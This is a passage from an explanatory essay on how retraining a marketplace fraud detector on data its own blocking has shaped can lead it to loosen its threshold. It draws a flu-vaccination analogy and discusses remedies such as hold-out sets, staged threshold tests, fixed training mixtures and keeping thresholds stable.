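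The calculation fails if fraud also changes for other reasons. If a holiday season adds 0.5 points during the second round, the prediction falls by only 0.25, and the platform would estimate the effect at −0.5. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) develops a framework for such mixed changes and identifies conditions under which repeated retraining keeps up with them. But a platform can better measure the detector's own effect by comparing categories with different thresholds in the same week, since the season affects them all.

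### Keeping a detector from loosening itself

Doctors face a similar problem when they act on risk scores. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, give the example of flu vaccination. A high predicted risk leads to widespread vaccination, which lowers the number of cases. A new model that ignores the vaccinations would then suggest that people no longer need the vaccine. In their analysis, successive scores may settle at a level that already includes their own effect, or alternate between two values. They alternate if, near the level where predicted and actual risk match, raising the predicted risk by one point lowers the actual risk by a point or more. A better method of fitting the model can make it perform worse, because the data it fits have changed.

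One proposed remedy is a hold-out set, a group of people for whom nobody acts on the score. A marketplace could let a random 1% of listings through regardless of their score and see which turn out to be fraudulent. This would be especially useful if the marketplace normally blocks suspicious listings without finding out whether they were fraudulent. But a hold-out can't measure how much fraud the detector deters. Unvaccinated patients can still catch the flu, whereas fraudsters don't know which listings are exempt, so they face almost the same risk as before and stay away from the hold-out too.

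To learn the effect of a looser threshold, the platform has to loosen it somewhere and give attackers time to notice. It can try this in a few randomly chosen categories first. It should also record how many attacks it receives at each threshold and use those counts, adjusted for season and growth, to compare settings. In the marketplace cycle, a record of the 2,000 attacks in month 1 would have been enough to prevent the switch in month 3.

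The platform can also train its classifier on a fixed mixture of honest and fraudulent listings, including frauds from before the crackdown, so that a listing's score doesn't fall merely because fraud has become rare. Jung and colleagues' argument that the threshold should not depend on the crime rate supports this approach. The platform still needs recent examples to recognize new forms of attack, and it should revise the threshold if it has evidence that attackers' payoffs or responses have changed.

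Automatic retraining may also weaken the platform's commitment to its threshold. Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu assume that a firm configures its detector before it decides whom to investigate, because changing the settings often requires extensive testing. Since changes take time, attackers can believe the settings will last. If the platform instead adjusts its threshold every month to the latest attack rate, fraudsters can expect it to relax the threshold after a quiet month, and an organized group could hold back its attacks until then.
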